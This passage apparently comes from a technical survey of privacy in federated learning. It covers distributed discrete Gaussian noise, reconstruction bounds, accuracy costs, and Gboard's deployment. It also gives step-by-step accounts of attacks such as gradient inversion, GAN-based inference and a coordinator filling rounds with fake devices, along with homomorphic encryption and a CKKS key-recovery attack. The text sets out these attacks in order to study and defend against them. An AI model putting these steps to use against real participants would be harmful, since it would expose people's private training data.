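Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo some m, but Gaussian noise takes fractional values. Participants cannot simply add Gaussian noise and round the result, because the usual proof of privacy applies to the sum of the unrounded numbers, which does not determine the sum of the rounded ones. For example, 0.4 + 0.4 and 0.8 + 0 both equal 0.8, but if each number is rounded first, the sums are 0 and 1.

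Kairouz, Liu and Steinke solve this in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* by rounding first and then adding noise that is already in whole numbers. Each participant does the following:

1. It clips its update and rescales it, which sets how fine the rounding will be.
2. It flips the signs of some entries, following a random pattern that everyone shares, and rotates the update so that large entries spread out over the whole list. An update of (8, 0) might become (5.7, 5.7), which has the same length. This makes it less likely that a number will exceed the range of the modular arithmetic and wrap around.
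3. It rounds each number up or down at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise. If the rounded update is too long, it rounds again.
4. It adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that takes only whole-number values.
5. It reduces the result modulo m and passes it to secure aggregation.

The coordinator reverses the rotation and rescaling on the sum. Discrete Gaussian shares do not add up to an exact discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is tiny. For two shares with a variance of 3 each, the probability of any total differs from its probability under an exact discrete Gaussian by at most about one part in a trillion. Some earlier proposals ignored the discrepancy. Others avoided it by having all participants generate the same noise from a shared seed, but then any participant could remove the noise.

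In tests on handwriting and on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, the method essentially matched the accuracy of central noise when participants sent enough bits per number. Sixteen or fewer were usually enough, although a test with 1,000 participants per round used 18. With only 12 bits, a model that predicted the tags on posts failed to converge except at the weakest privacy setting, an ε of 15.

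The values of ε in these tests hold only against an attacker who does not know who took part in each round. Someone who receives the finished model does not know this, but the coordinator does, because it contacted the participants. In the handwriting test, 100 of 3,400 writers took part in each of 1,500 rounds. By the rule of thumb above, ε would be roughly six times as large against the coordinator.

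### What ε means for reconstruction

A participant may care less about membership than about whether someone can recover their data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, derived a limit on this for an attacker who already knows every training example except one. If δ is zero, the attacker's chance of reconstructing that example is at most

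κ · e^ε

where κ is the chance of success with the best blind guess, made without seeing the output. If κ is one in a million and ε is 8, the limit is about 0.3%.

An ε of 8 gives almost no protection against membership inference, but it can prevent reconstruction because the attacker has much more to find out. The protection weakens when the attacker wants only a small fact. If the missing example is a photograph of a car and the attacker wants the four digits on its number plate, κ is one in 10,000 and the limit rises to 30%. If the attacker has already narrowed someone's diagnosis down to ten possibilities, an ε of 8 gives no guarantee at all.

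Gaussian noise always leaves δ above zero, so this formula does not cover it. Balle and colleagues give a second formula that uses concentrated differential privacy, a variant suited to Gaussian noise. It measures privacy loss by a single number ρ, and again smaller is better. The limit is then

exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

as long as ρ is less than ln(1/κ). For a κ of one in a million and a ρ of 1, it comes to 0.06%.

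Hayes and colleagues tested how close real attacks come to such limits. Their attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, as a coordinator would under local noise, and has a list of ten candidates for the missing example, so a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of all the examples it knows and compares the remainder with the gradient each candidate would have produced. It then picks the candidate that matches best across all the steps.

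Two training runs with the same ε can have different risks of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits for 100 steps, adjusting the noise for each batch size to keep ε at 4 and δ at one in 100,000. When each step used about 1% of the examples, their reconstruction attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the theoretical limit for any attack was about 20%. When each step used nearly all the examples, the attack succeeded about 32% of the time, and the limit was about 35%. Participants who want to know their risk of reconstruction therefore need the noise level, the number of steps and the sampling rate as well as ε.

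Reconstruction was much harder without a list of candidates. An attack that searched for the missing image directly began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Those figures describe only one attack, though.

Protecting against reconstruction alone can reduce accuracy only slightly. Hayes and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an existing image network on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy. Its accuracy was 93.9% without noise, 91.3% at an ε of 100, 89.1% at 10 and 61.9% at 1. Most of the loss came between 10 and 1, where protection against membership inference starts to become meaningful. They trained on centrally held data, which avoids the extra noise that local differential privacy requires.

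### What local noise costs

Measured losses from local noise are often severe. In Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, 20 participants trained image classifiers with noise added before the coordinator saw anything, at an ε of 4. The simplest method, DP-FedAvg, is federated averaging with clipping and noise, while PPSGD and CENTAUR are more elaborate. Accuracy was as follows:

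| Data | No noise | DP-FedAvg | CENTAUR | PPSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 70.0% | 29.1% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 72.8% | 35.1% | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85.7% | 59.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |

All three methods made reconstructed images unrecognisable in a standard search-based attack. The accuracy figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because the researchers who reported them were comparing these methods with their own defence. Even so, the differences within each row show that a method's design matters a good deal. On handwriting, PPSGD lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while DP-FedAvg lost more than half its accuracy.

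Local noise can make a shared model worse than the models participants train alone. *Private Computation Space* (2026) found this on one task when it compared several arrangements for agricultural sites. Central noise, added inside sealed hardware, left the shared model usable. On two other tasks, the shared model with central noise beat the worst single-site model by 22.4% and 9.1%.

Some of the accuracy lost to noise can be avoided. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) found that a fixed amount of local noise made training unstable and diagnoses less accurate, especially at strict privacy settings. An adaptive scheme gained 5 to 7 percentage points over fixed noise under equivalent privacy constraints. The same amount of noise can also do more harm in federated training. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) trained the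 same image model with and without federation, using the same clipping limit and noise multiplier, at an ε of 3. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 76.1% with all the data in one place and 45.4% with federated training. Changing how the model learned raised federated accuracy by 11.2 points.

A low ε can be misleading if δ is large. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) reports 22.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%, at an ε of only 0.16. But its δ is 0.02, one divided by the batch size of 50. A program that published one random example from every batch of 50 would satisfy the same δ with an ε of zero.

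For the wearables example, the most relevant figures come from *GraMFedDHAR* (2025), which trained activity classifiers with federated learning and differential privacy. Accuracy was over 95% without noise, 90% at an ε of 2.5, and no more than about 50% at an ε of 0.1. A modest privacy guarantee may therefore be practical for activity recognition, but a very strict one would leave the classifier wrong about half the time.

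### Noise from a trusted server: Gboard

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how phones trained the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. The server combined the phones' updates and then added noise, using an algorithm called DP-FTRL. The privacy guarantee relies on limiting how often each phone takes part, rather than on keeping the random choice of participants secret. It covers everything a user has typed that is used for training, not just single sentences.

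The first such model, for Spanish, went into use in February 2022 with a ρ of 0.81. A later model for US English had a ρ of 1.31 and was almost as useful as its predecessor without differential privacy, partly because Google had first trained it on public web text. With δ at one in a million, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 7.5 for the Spanish model and 9.8 for the US English one. By Balle and colleagues' formula, someone with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a user's data without the US English model would have at most a 0.13% chance with it.

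None of this limited what the server could learn from the updates it received. Users had to rely on Google's internal controls for that. The service that combined the updates did not log individual updates or give anyone access to them, and it was separate from the Gboard team. Access lists, code reviews and a rule requiring several people's authorisation enforced the separation. These controls make it harder for a curious employee to see the updates, but users cannot check them from their phones.

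In June 2023 Google launched a US English model that combined DP-FTRL with secure aggregation and a little noise from each phone. It was as useful as the previous model and had a lower ρ of 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 4. Zhang and colleagues credit the lower ρ to better preliminary training and tighter limits on participation, among other changes. Secure aggregation kept the server from seeing individual updates, but only if the server followed the protocol. Gboard's later system relies on sealed hardware instead.

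### Changing gradients without a guarantee

Because calibrated noise makes the model less accurate, many researchers have looked for ways to disturb an update that reduce accuracy less. One is pruning, which sets the update's smallest entries to zero. Another, Soteria, masks part of the gradient in the last fully connected layer, choosing the entries that seem to reveal most about the input. These methods guarantee no limit on what an attacker can learn, so the only evidence for them is that particular attacks have failed.

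Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, show how weak that evidence can be. They measured how closely reconstructed images resembled the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. On CIFAR-10, pruning 90% of the gradient reduced the score to below 0.04 for three older attacks and lowered accuracy only from 91.2% to 89.7%. A newer attack, CI-Net, which uses a generative model to fill in plausible detail, still scored 0.85. On chest X-rays, CI-Net scored 0.96 against the Soteria defence, about the same as with no defence. The smaller of two Gaussian noise levels also failed, leaving CI-Net with a score of 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The larger reduced the score to 0.29 but lowered accuracy by six points.

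CI-Net was not designed to defeat these defences. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, could do even better, for example by ignoring the pruned entries and matching only the rest. Ren and Zhang acknowledge that many existing defences struggle against adaptive attacks.

Ren and Zhang's own method, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient and in proportion to its length. In its stronger setting, it cut CI-Net's score on CIFAR-10 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by one point. Under the definition above, NODE cannot give the same differential privacy as Gaussian noise, although Ren and Zhang argue that it does, given an assumption about the size of individual gradients. The angle between the true gradient and the noisy one is fixed, so anyone who knows the setting can calculate the true gradient's exact length from the update. In the stronger setting, it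 is one tenth of the update's length. Two sets of data whose gradients differ in length can therefore never produce the same output, which no useful ε and δ allow.

HyperFL++, the defence that Guo and colleagues propose, has a similar gap between its test results and its guarantees. Each participant keeps part of its model private and shares only a second network that generates the rest. This blocked reconstruction about as well as noise did, and in most tests it was more accurate than ordinary federated averaging. But the reconstruction tests used only one attack, from 2020. The argument that stronger attacks would fail depends on how hard the attacker's search appears to be, and exact attacks have already overcome similar obstacles in ordinary federated learning.

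## What if participants collude with the coordinator, or are invented by it?

Secure aggregation and distributed noise protect a participant only as part of a group. If the other members help the coordinator, it can recover the participant's update by subtracting their contributions from the total.

In the earlier example, the numbers 5, 7 and 9 added up to 21. If participant 2 tells the coordinator its number, 7, the coordinator learns that the other two add up to 14, but not exactly what either one is. If participant 3 also reveals its 9, the coordinator can work out that participant 1's number is 5. The two colluders don't even have to reveal their individual numbers, because their total, 16, is enough.

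As with the disabled-model attack, better cryptography cannot prevent this, because the coordinator uses only the correct answer. The sum has to either include more numbers that the coordinator doesn't know or be inexact. If it contains random noise, subtraction gives 5 plus the noise. Where participants share a decryption key or a projection matrix, a single colluder may be enough.

### What a participant can learn alone

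In ordinary federated learning, participants receive the new model after each round. A participant that takes part in two consecutive rounds can subtract the old parameters from the new ones, adjust for the learning rate to get the average update, and then remove its own contribution. If only two hospitals train together, each can compute the other's update this way, even if secure aggregation hides both updates from the coordinator.

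*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) used these differences between successive models to infer properties of other participants' data. The attacker needs its own examples with and without the property to learn how it affects an update. In one test, the participants trained a classifier to tell men from women in photographs. The attacker scored 0.9 at detecting whether a certain person appeared in a batch, on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5, even when half the photographs in the batch showed other people. In another test, the participants trained on reviews of doctors, and the attacker inferred the reviewed doctor's speciality every time.

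Membership inference also worked on a model trained on people's location histories. The attacker identified every history used in training, and 99% of the histories it flagged had been used. An active attacker can also train its own copy of the model to recognise the property, which pushes the shared model to represent it more distinctly.

These attacks work best in small groups. With photographs, they weakened once there were more than about a dozen participants, but with written reviews, the attacker could still identify many reviewers among 30 participants. In a group of three or more, the attacker may learn that somebody's data have a property without learning whose. Sharing fewer gradients did not stop the attacks. Adding enough noise to hide everything one participant contributed prevented the model from learning, because that much noise requires thousands of participants and Melis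 and colleagues had far fewer.

A participant may also be able to reconstruct its peers' images. In the attack described in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data* (Wilson, 2025), the participant follows the protocol for two rounds and treats the average update as if one large participant had computed it. It then runs the usual search for images that would give the same update, and cleans up the results with an image generator called a diffusion model. It can test its guesses about the learning rate or the total number of images by checking whether its own images come back.

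Each participant in Wilson's tests had 16 photographs and took three local steps. Reconstructions were recognisable in groups of two, four and eight participants, but only some were in groups of 16. The conditions favoured the attacker, since each participant reused its 16 photographs at every step and the attack took place after the first round. One of the two clean-up methods starts from a random picture of the right class and reshapes it to resemble the blurred reconstruction, so a sharp result may contain invented detail.

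*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports a test with many more local steps, 100 per participant. Each participant had 50 images of handwritten characters. The attacker knew the labels and reconstructed 65.5% of the images from one participant's update, 42.1% from the average of two and 29.7% from the average of four. In a group of three, a curious participant could subtract its own update and attack the average of the other two.

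An older attack needs only the shared model. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples and another judges how realistic they are. Here the shared model acts as the judge. Suppose the victim's phone holds all the photographs labelled "Alice":

1. The attacker generates faces and adjusts them until the shared model classifies them as Alice.
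2. It adds these faces to its own training data under a false label, such as "Eve".
3. The shared model begins to confuse the two, so the victim's next updates teach it finer details of Alice's face.
4. The attacker uses the improved model to generate better faces, and repeats the process.

Secure aggregation does not help, because the attacker never looks at an individual update. Noise that hides only single examples does not help either, because the attacker is trying to learn what the examples have in common. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy covering all of a participant's data could help.

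Melis and colleagues object that the attack produces a typical member of a class rather than a training example. The two look alike only when all members of the class look alike, as with photographs of one person. They also knew of no real system in which one participant held all the data for a class. For the activity classifier, the attack would produce a generic recording of stair climbing, which is what the wearers agreed to share. The attack would be much more intrusive against a model that identified wearers by their gait, because each class would be a person.

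### Filling a round with fakes

A coordinator that has no accomplices can create some. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, argue that this defeats secure aggregation and distributed noise together. Both defences rely on other honest participants, and the coordinator can make sure that there are none, because it registers devices and chooses who takes part:

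1. It registers some fake devices, which may be a small fraction of the whole population.
2. For one round, it selects a single real target and gives all the other places to fakes.
3. It sends out a model with altered first-layer weights, which make each neuron respond to few examples.
4. The target computes its update honestly and adds its share of the noise. The fakes return zeros and add no noise.
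5. Secure aggregation correctly adds everything up, and the sum is the target's update with the target's own noise.
6. The coordinator divides weight gradients by bias gradients to recover the target's examples.

The fake participants can send any values the coordinator knows, not only zeros, because the coordinator can subtract them. Unlike the attack that sends disabled models to honest participants, this one also removes all the noise except the target's. In the main tests, the total noise on each number was meant to be 0.1 times the clipping limit, divided among 100 participants, and the target's share was only about 0.01 times the limit.

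Boenisch and colleagues also tested rounds that the coordinator could only partly fill. There were 50 participants, and the target held 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10:

| Real participants, including the target | Target's photographs that the coordinator could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first case, which does not match its table. The percentages also count all photographs that the coordinator could separate from the rest of the batch, even those too noisy to recognise. A typical single copy was almost entirely noise.

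The coordinator can improve on this because the altered weights give it many copies of the same image. In a batch of 100, some images appeared alone in as many as 70 of the 1,000 neurons, each time with different noise. Averaging 49 copies makes the noise seven times smaller. The coordinator does not know which copies show the same image, so it discards the noisiest, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group. With batches of 10 and 20 images, this produced recognisable pictures. The attack also recovered film reviews by replacing each noisy embedding with the nearest real token.

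The noise in these tests would be weak even if every participant were honest. By the earlier rule of thumb, total noise of 0.1 times the clipping limit gives an ε above 30 for a single round. With ten times as much total noise, each of 100 participants would add a share of 0.1 times the clipping limit, and the pictures would be much harder to recover. In a round of 10,000 participants, however, each share would fall back to 0.01.

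The coordinator recovered some examples far more clearly than others, although all had the same clipping and noise. Clipping limits the length of the gradient for a whole layer, but the coordinator reads each example from a single neuron's part of it. Suppose a gradient is clipped to length 1 and the noise on each part is 0.1. If 100 neurons contribute equally, each part has size 0.1, the same as the noise. If one neuron accounts for the entire gradient, its part has size 1, ten times the noise. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have larger gradients, so unusual examples may again be the most exposed.

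A coordinator can exploit this uneven leakage by adding an output class that never occurs and connecting it strongly to only a few neurons. The gradient then concentrates in those neurons, and the examples they isolate become clearer. Participants who look at the model can easily notice the extra class. Uneven leakage is consistent with differential privacy, which sets the same upper limit for everyone but does not promise that everyone's data leaks equally.

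### Could a coordinator really do this?

The main practical evidence comes from Google. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) added 189 artificial devices to the training of a Spanish next-word model for Gboard. To test whether the model would memorise unusual phrases, they planted 27 random five-word phrases on these devices. The model memorised no phrase that was on only one device, but it memorised every phrase that was on 16 devices with at least 14 copies on each.

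The artificial devices took part 10 to 100 times as often as real phones, because they were always available and ignored the scheduling rule that makes phones wait between rounds. Each of the 189 devices joined about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, so an average round of 20,000 participants included roughly 109 of them, or about 0.5%. The experiment shows that an operator can insert devices into a live system and have them selected very often, but not that it can fill a round with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues also assumed throughout that the server was trustworthy. But the operator also decides how large a round is, and 189 artificial devices would be enough to fill all but one place in a round of 190 if the phones accepted one that small.

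Boenisch and colleagues concede that their attacker is strong and that obtaining the devices would cost money. They suggest that a few employees could carry out the attack without their company's approval, since two or three people can often approve a code change. The employees would need to misbehave in only a few rounds.

In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) include the attack in the threat model for Google's newer system. They describe an operator who combines one real user's data with zeros from many simulated users, and they state that secure aggregation gives no protection against this. The danger is smaller for hospitals that know one another by name, although real hospitals can still collude.

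### Taking the choice away from the coordinator

A coordinator that can choose freely among real devices may not need fake ones. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes how a server can extract a victim's update from securely aggregated results by manipulating which devices are selected, and proposes a random selection that participants can verify through a public blockchain.

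Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, achieve verifiable selection without a blockchain by having each device draw its own lottery number:

1. The coordinator announces the round number, the number of registered devices and the number of places.
2. Each device combines the round number with its secret key to produce a random-looking number, along with a proof that it followed the rule. It cannot choose the number, and nobody without the key can predict it.
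3. Devices with a number below a set threshold come forward. The threshold admits about 30% more devices than there are places, so that the round rarely falls short.
4. The coordinator drops the surplus and sends the final list, with all the proofs, to everyone on it.
5. Each participant checks the proofs, the length of the list, the size of the population and that the round number is new. It then signs the list, and it continues only if the others have signed the same one.

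Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 devices collude with the coordinator and each round has 200 places. A coordinator that could choose the participants freely could fill every place with colluders. Under Lotto, an average of 1.3 colluders come forward, and the chance that they take more than 5% of the places is about 1.3 in ten million. For a training run with distributed noise in this scenario, Jiang, Ye and colleagues calculate an ε of 1.8 with Lotto and 265 without it. In tests with up to 700 devices, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most about 10%, though the participants' part took up to 40% longer.

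Lotto can only make the participants in a round resemble the population of registered devices. The coordinator can still skew the selection somewhat by dropping only honest devices when more come forward than it needs. With 260 candidates for 200 places, it could surround one real participant with fakes if about 77% of all registered devices were fake. It still could not choose its victim, because any particular device comes forward in only about one round in 770.

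The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to register a fake participant. Lotto needs a key registry that the coordinator does not control, and Jiang, Ye and colleagues point to one in Hong Kong that requires personal identity documents. Such a check would make fakes harder to register, but many phone owners might not want to identify themselves to help improve a keyboard. Without such a check, as Boenisch and colleagues point out, a malicious coordinator could register its fakes before training begins.

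Device checks do not solve this problem if the coordinator runs them. Zhang and colleagues report that phones in the Gboard system send the server an attestation token, which the service discards before combining the updates. The token can help Google keep out fake devices run by outsiders, but a phone cannot use it to check the other phones in its round. Even if participants could check one another's tokens, a coordinator could buy a few hundred genuine phones.

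It would not help to make every participant prove that it computed its update correctly and added the right noise, because fake participants could do both. The coordinator would still know their data and noise, and could subtract them.

Several servers could share the decision about who takes part. *CRSF* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, combining sensor readings without revealing them. In the earlier protocol it improves on, a single server decided which readings to include, so it could exclude honest sensors and keep corrupt ones. In CRSF, four servers agree on the list, and the protocol tolerates one corrupt server that colludes with some of the sensors. The computation took about a second with up to 261 sensors. However, model updates are far longer than sensor readings, and four servers run by the same company would offer little protection from that company.

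Peer-to-peer training removes the central coordinator. Biscotti, one such system, uses a blockchain to select participants whose past updates resembled those of many others. Boenisch and colleagues object that fake participants can build a good record by sending ordinary updates, then neglect duties that the system does not score, such as supplying noise for others' updates. In 2023 they knew of no prominent deployment of these designs. Decentralisation also does not protect data from curious peers, and Hitaj and colleagues say that their attack works in decentralised training too.

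### Protection for a participant who may be alone

A participant who adds full local noise has the same privacy guarantee even if the other 99 participants are fake, but this noise makes the results less accurate, as described earlier. Eichner and colleagues also require a guarantee that holds even if all the other users are fake, but they aim to provide it by adding noise centrally, inside sealed hardware.

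Boenisch and colleagues considered whether a cryptographic protocol could add enough noise to the sum without relying on the participants to supply it. They knew of no such protocol and expected the overhead to be impractical for updates as large as a neural network's. They advised taking part only if the coordinator is trustworthy or the participant can protect itself fully.

A phone's owner may be unable to refuse unless the software offers a way to opt out, because the software is usually proprietary and runs where the owner cannot inspect it. Someone who controlled the software could hide a refusal by sending random updates, but this would make the model worse.

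## Can the coordinator compute on data it cannot decrypt?

Homomorphic encryption lets a coordinator do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. The coordinator can use it to add up encrypted updates, which takes fairly little computation, or to train a model on encrypted raw data, which in 2026 is still practical only for small models. In both cases, the protection depends on who holds the decryption key.

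### Adding up encrypted updates

Many current schemes encrypt a number by adding a random multiple of a secret key and a little random noise. In a toy version, the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000. To encrypt 5, a participant scales it up to 500, picks a random number, say 12, and computes 12 × 7 + 500 + 1 = 585, where the 1 is the noise. The ciphertext, or encrypted number, is the pair (12, 585).

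Suppose participants with the numbers 7, 9 and 5 send (30, 908), (41, 1189) and (12, 585). The coordinator adds the pairs entry by entry and gets (83, 2682). Anyone who knows the key, which is also 7 in this example, can calculate 2682 − 83 × 7 = 2101, divide by 100 and round to get the sum, 21.

An attacker could find a key as short as 7 by trial and error. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and as far as anyone knows, the noise makes it infeasible to work them out from ciphertexts alone. Real schemes also have a separate public key that lets people encrypt data without being able to decrypt it.

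*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of addition to train neural networks. The participants share a decryption key that the coordinator does not have. They download the encrypted model, decrypt it, compute gradients on their own data and send back the encrypted gradients, which the coordinator adds to the encrypted model. The encryption itself does not reduce accuracy, and unlike in secure aggregation, the coordinator never sees the sum of the gradients.

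The participants, however, see the model and can compare successive versions, as in ordinary federated learning. If the coordinator adds gradients one at a time, the difference between two consecutive versions reveals a single participant's gradient.

The shared key is a more serious weakness. A participant who gives it to the coordinator exposes everyone, because the coordinator can then decrypt every ciphertext it has stored under that key. For the first participant, it computes 585 − 12 × 7 = 501, which reveals the value 5. *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) identifies this collusion risk in traditional single-key schemes. A coordinator that can register a fake participant can get the key without an accomplice. With pairwise masking, by contrast, one colluder among 100 participants can reveal very little about the others.

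### Splitting the key

Instead of all holding the same key, participants can each hold only a part of it. Suppose three participants hold key shares of 2, 4 and 1. The full key is their sum, 7, but nobody ever computes it. To decrypt (83, 2682), each participant multiplies 83 by their share and sends the result to the coordinator, which receives 166, 332 and 83. The coordinator adds these to get 581 and subtracts that from 2682 to get 2101, as before. *PRoVeFL* (2026) splits the key among several servers this way, so a single honest server can block decryption.

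The messages in this toy version reveal the shares, since 166 divided by 83 is 2. Real participants therefore add "smudging noise" to their partial results. This noise has to be large to stop recent attacks, which requires larger ciphertexts. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) proposes a lighter protocol for averaging, in which participants encrypt under their own keys and cancel the encryption noise during decryption instead of covering it with more noise.

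In multi-key encryption, participants also generate their keys independently. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) describes how a result computed from several participants' ciphertexts ends up encrypted under all their keys. Decrypting it then requires a partial decryption from each of them.

If decryption requires every participant, the data can stay protected even when all but one collude, but a single lost connection prevents decryption. With a threshold scheme, such as the one in *HE-OFT* (2026), any t participants can decrypt but fewer cannot. As in secure aggregation, a higher threshold protects against more colluders but tolerates fewer dropouts. The *HE-OFT* tests used the strictest setting, which requires every participant.

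### When a decrypted result exposes the key

Many machine-learning systems use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works with fractions and treats the encryption noise as a small rounding error, so in the toy example it would return 21.01 instead of 21.

Li and Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021) that this extra precision can reveal the secret key. A coordinator that holds the ciphertext (83, 2682) and learns the decrypted result, 21.01, can calculate 2682 − 2101 = 581 and divide by 83 to get the key, 7. If it learned only the rounded sum, 21, the subtraction would give 582, which is wrong by an unknown amount of noise. Real keys are much longer, but real ciphertexts are also longer and provide enough equations to solve for the key.

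Ordinary federated learning creates the conditions for this attack, which requires only an honest-but-curious coordinator. The coordinator adds the encrypted updates, the participants decrypt the sum, and the coordinator receives the result to update the model. Encryption that is secure as long as decrypted results stay private is therefore not enough.

The usual remedy is to add fresh noise, called smudging noise, to a result before sharing it. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) does this, and also guards against a newer attack on threshold schemes, in which someone collects partial decryptions from different sets of participants, cancels the smudging noise and recovers the key shares. To prevent this, it replaces all the keys in every round, which adds negligible overhead compared with local training and communication. It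 still assumes that participants do not collude.

### Encrypting only part of an update

Encrypted updates are much larger than ordinary ones, so some systems encrypt only the most sensitive entries. FedML-HE (2023) ranks the model's parameters by how much their updates seem to depend on private data, and encrypts the updates to the highest-ranked ones. SHE-LoRA (2025) applies selective encryption to LoRA, which adapts a language model by training small additional matrices while keeping the original weights fixed. Its participants negotiate which entries to encrypt.

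Selective encryption hides the chosen entries as well as full encryption would, but the rest remain readable. In the earlier example with two sensor readings, 0.2 and 0.5, the update contained −0.06 and −0.15 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. If the participant encrypted only the bias entry, the coordinator could no longer recover the readings by division, but it could still tell from the weight entries that the second reading was two and a half times the first. As with pruning, deciding that an entry can be left unprotected requires judging which attacks are possible.

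### Why training on encrypted data is slow

If participants encrypt their raw data instead, the coordinator has to do all the training arithmetic, including multiplication, on ciphertexts. The first two ciphertexts in the toy example are (12, 585) and (30, 908). If s is the unknown key, the hidden numbers are 585 − 12s and 908 − 30s. Their product contains a term in s², so the new ciphertext has three parts instead of two, and another multiplication would make it longer. The coordinator uses a special public key to shrink the ciphertext back to two parts.

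Multiplication also increases the noise and the scale. The hidden numbers were really 501 and 698, and their product is 349,698. Both numbers were scaled up by 100, so the product stands for 34.97 instead of 35. It is also far above the modulus of 10,000, so a real scheme has to start with a much larger modulus. Dividing by 100 restores the original scale but uses up some of that modulus. Each such loss is called a level, and a ciphertext with no levels left cannot be multiplied again.

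A procedure called bootstrapping restores the levels without decrypting anything, but in CKKS it does not remove the accumulated noise (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025, *ReBoot*). It is also very slow. On a consumer graphics card, an addition took 0.11 milliseconds, a multiplication with its clean-up steps took 5.8, and one bootstrapping operation took 473 (Mihara, 2026, *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*). Each operation can process up to 32,768 numbers packed into one ciphertext.

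Activation functions are another difficulty. Computing ReLU requires checking whether a number is positive, which the coordinator cannot do directly with only addition and multiplication. Pirillo and Colombo therefore replace such functions with polynomials. For the comparison with ReBoot, Mihara used z² + z, which needs only one multiplication. More accurate substitutes generally use more levels.

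CryptoNets (2016) avoids much of this difficulty because its server only makes predictions, applying an already trained network to encrypted inputs. A prediction needs a fixed number of multiplications, while training updates the encrypted weights at every step and uses the results in the next. CryptoNets' speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast encrypted training would be.

Early schemes also produced very large ciphertexts. Jiang and colleagues calculated that one of them, designed to train simple linear classifiers, turned a 4-byte integer into 65,536 bytes, so one megabyte of training data would become about 16.4 gigabytes. Packing many numbers into each ciphertext has since made this expansion much smaller. With Mihara's settings, a ciphertext takes up at most about 28 megabytes, roughly 220 times the size of the 32,768 ordinary 4-byte numbers it can hold. The ratio is much higher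 for a sensor that sends only a few readings at a time.

### How large a model can train under encryption?

For years, researchers training models under encryption mostly limited themselves to logistic regression or the last layer of an existing network. Sav and colleagues, who built POSEIDON (described below), cite an earlier attempt to train a small neural network this way that took 40 minutes to process one batch of 60 examples, even with 30 processor threads.

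Pirillo and Colombo's ReBoot trained whole networks in CKKS without help from the data owner during training. It divides a deep network into blocks, each trained on its own error signal, which avoids the long chain of multiplications needed to pass errors back through every layer.

Mihara trained one of ReBoot's smaller networks, with 6,784 weights, on 4,800 handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Ten passes over the data took 49 minutes on the graphics card, compared with 41 hours for Mihara's own program on an ordinary processor. Accuracy was 90.35%, almost the same as the 90.41% for identical training without encryption, though both figures come from a single set of starting weights. Mihara also estimated that ReBoot's published settings provide about 122 bits of security, slightly below the usual standard of 128. The shortfall doesn't make the encryption practical to break, but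 it makes direct speed comparisons less fair.

Language models are harder to train on encrypted data. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a two-layer model with LoRA on a powerful data-centre graphics card. One training step on 16 short passages took 651 seconds, compared with 5,238 for the previous best method on the same hardware. Bootstrapping took 63% of the time. *FELID* replaced the model's usual attention calculation with one better suited to encryption, and folded the activation functions into the bootstrapping step. The average score on three language tasks was 0.736 with encryption and 0.755 without it.

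At that speed, one pass over 1,000 passages would take more than 11 hours. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) extrapolates that the earlier method would take 47 minutes per example for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Even if FELID's eightfold speedup carried over, each example would take about six minutes.

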